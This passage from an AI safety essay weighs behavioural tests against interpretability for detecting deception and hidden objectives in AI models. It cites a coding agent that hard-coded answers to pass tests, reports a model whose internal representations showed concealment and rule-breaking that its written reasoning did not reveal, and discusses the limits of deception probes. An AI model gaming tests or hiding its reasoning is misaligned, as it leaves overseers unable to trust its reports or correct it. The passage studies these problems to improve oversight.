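Researchers disagree about how much of this assurance can rest on behaviour. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that we should study AI agents as scientists study people and animals, by observing them systematically and changing their surroundings. They give the example of two coding agents whose programs pass every test, although one agent hard-coded the answers to particular cases and the other fixed the underlying fault. The agents' edits reveal this difference even though their scores are the same.

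Formally, they say that a score M does not identify a property φ, such as an agent's strategy, if two policies can have the same M but different φ. A good behavioural test adds a measurement B that differs whenever φ differs. Moving the coin in CoinRun provided such a measurement for two named objectives.

Despite its title, the paper by Cherep and colleagues mainly criticises scoring agents only by results. They call the study of internals complementary, though they think its findings are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. They also draw on animal research for the lesson that failing to detect a capacity does not prove it is absent.

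Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to measure its bias. They argue that showing the absence of deception or a hidden objective requires evidence from the model's internals, but admit that methods for inspecting internals are not yet mature enough to provide this evidence alone. The identifiability results support their doubts about behavioural evidence, since even complete knowledge of a policy can leave its reward ambiguous, and testers see only a sample of what a model does.

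The case for inspecting a model's internals is more mixed. Linear probes, for example, reportedly caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, such a probe would flag about 100 honest answers for every deceptive one. The auditing game run by Marks and colleagues has also been cited as a success for interpretability tools, though access to the training data seems to have mattered more.

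Inspecting a model's internals can still reveal things that a transcript does not. Anthropic reported interpretability evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. *Section 4a* reports that in Claude Mythos Preview, representations of concealment and rule-breaking were active during such actions even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them.

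It is difficult to know what these representations mean. Researchers interpret a pattern by seeing when it is active and what changes when they alter it, so evidence from internals depends partly on evidence from behaviour. A probe trained on familiar kinds of lie may not detect an unfamiliar one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider standard behavioural safety measures too weak against deceptive alignment, but say it is unclear whether current methods of studying internals are sufficient. They warn that relying on such methods risks false confidence if the understanding they provide is partial or incorrect. Seth and Sankarapu recognise this danger and want three kinds of internal evidence, so that no single kind is decisive.

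They also say they would change their minds if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without using internals, or if internal evidence turned out to be no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. Blind audits could compare the two kinds of evidence by giving two groups of auditors the same models and training data, and letting only one group examine the internals. The auditing game did not make this comparison, because the team that failed had access to neither the internals nor the data.
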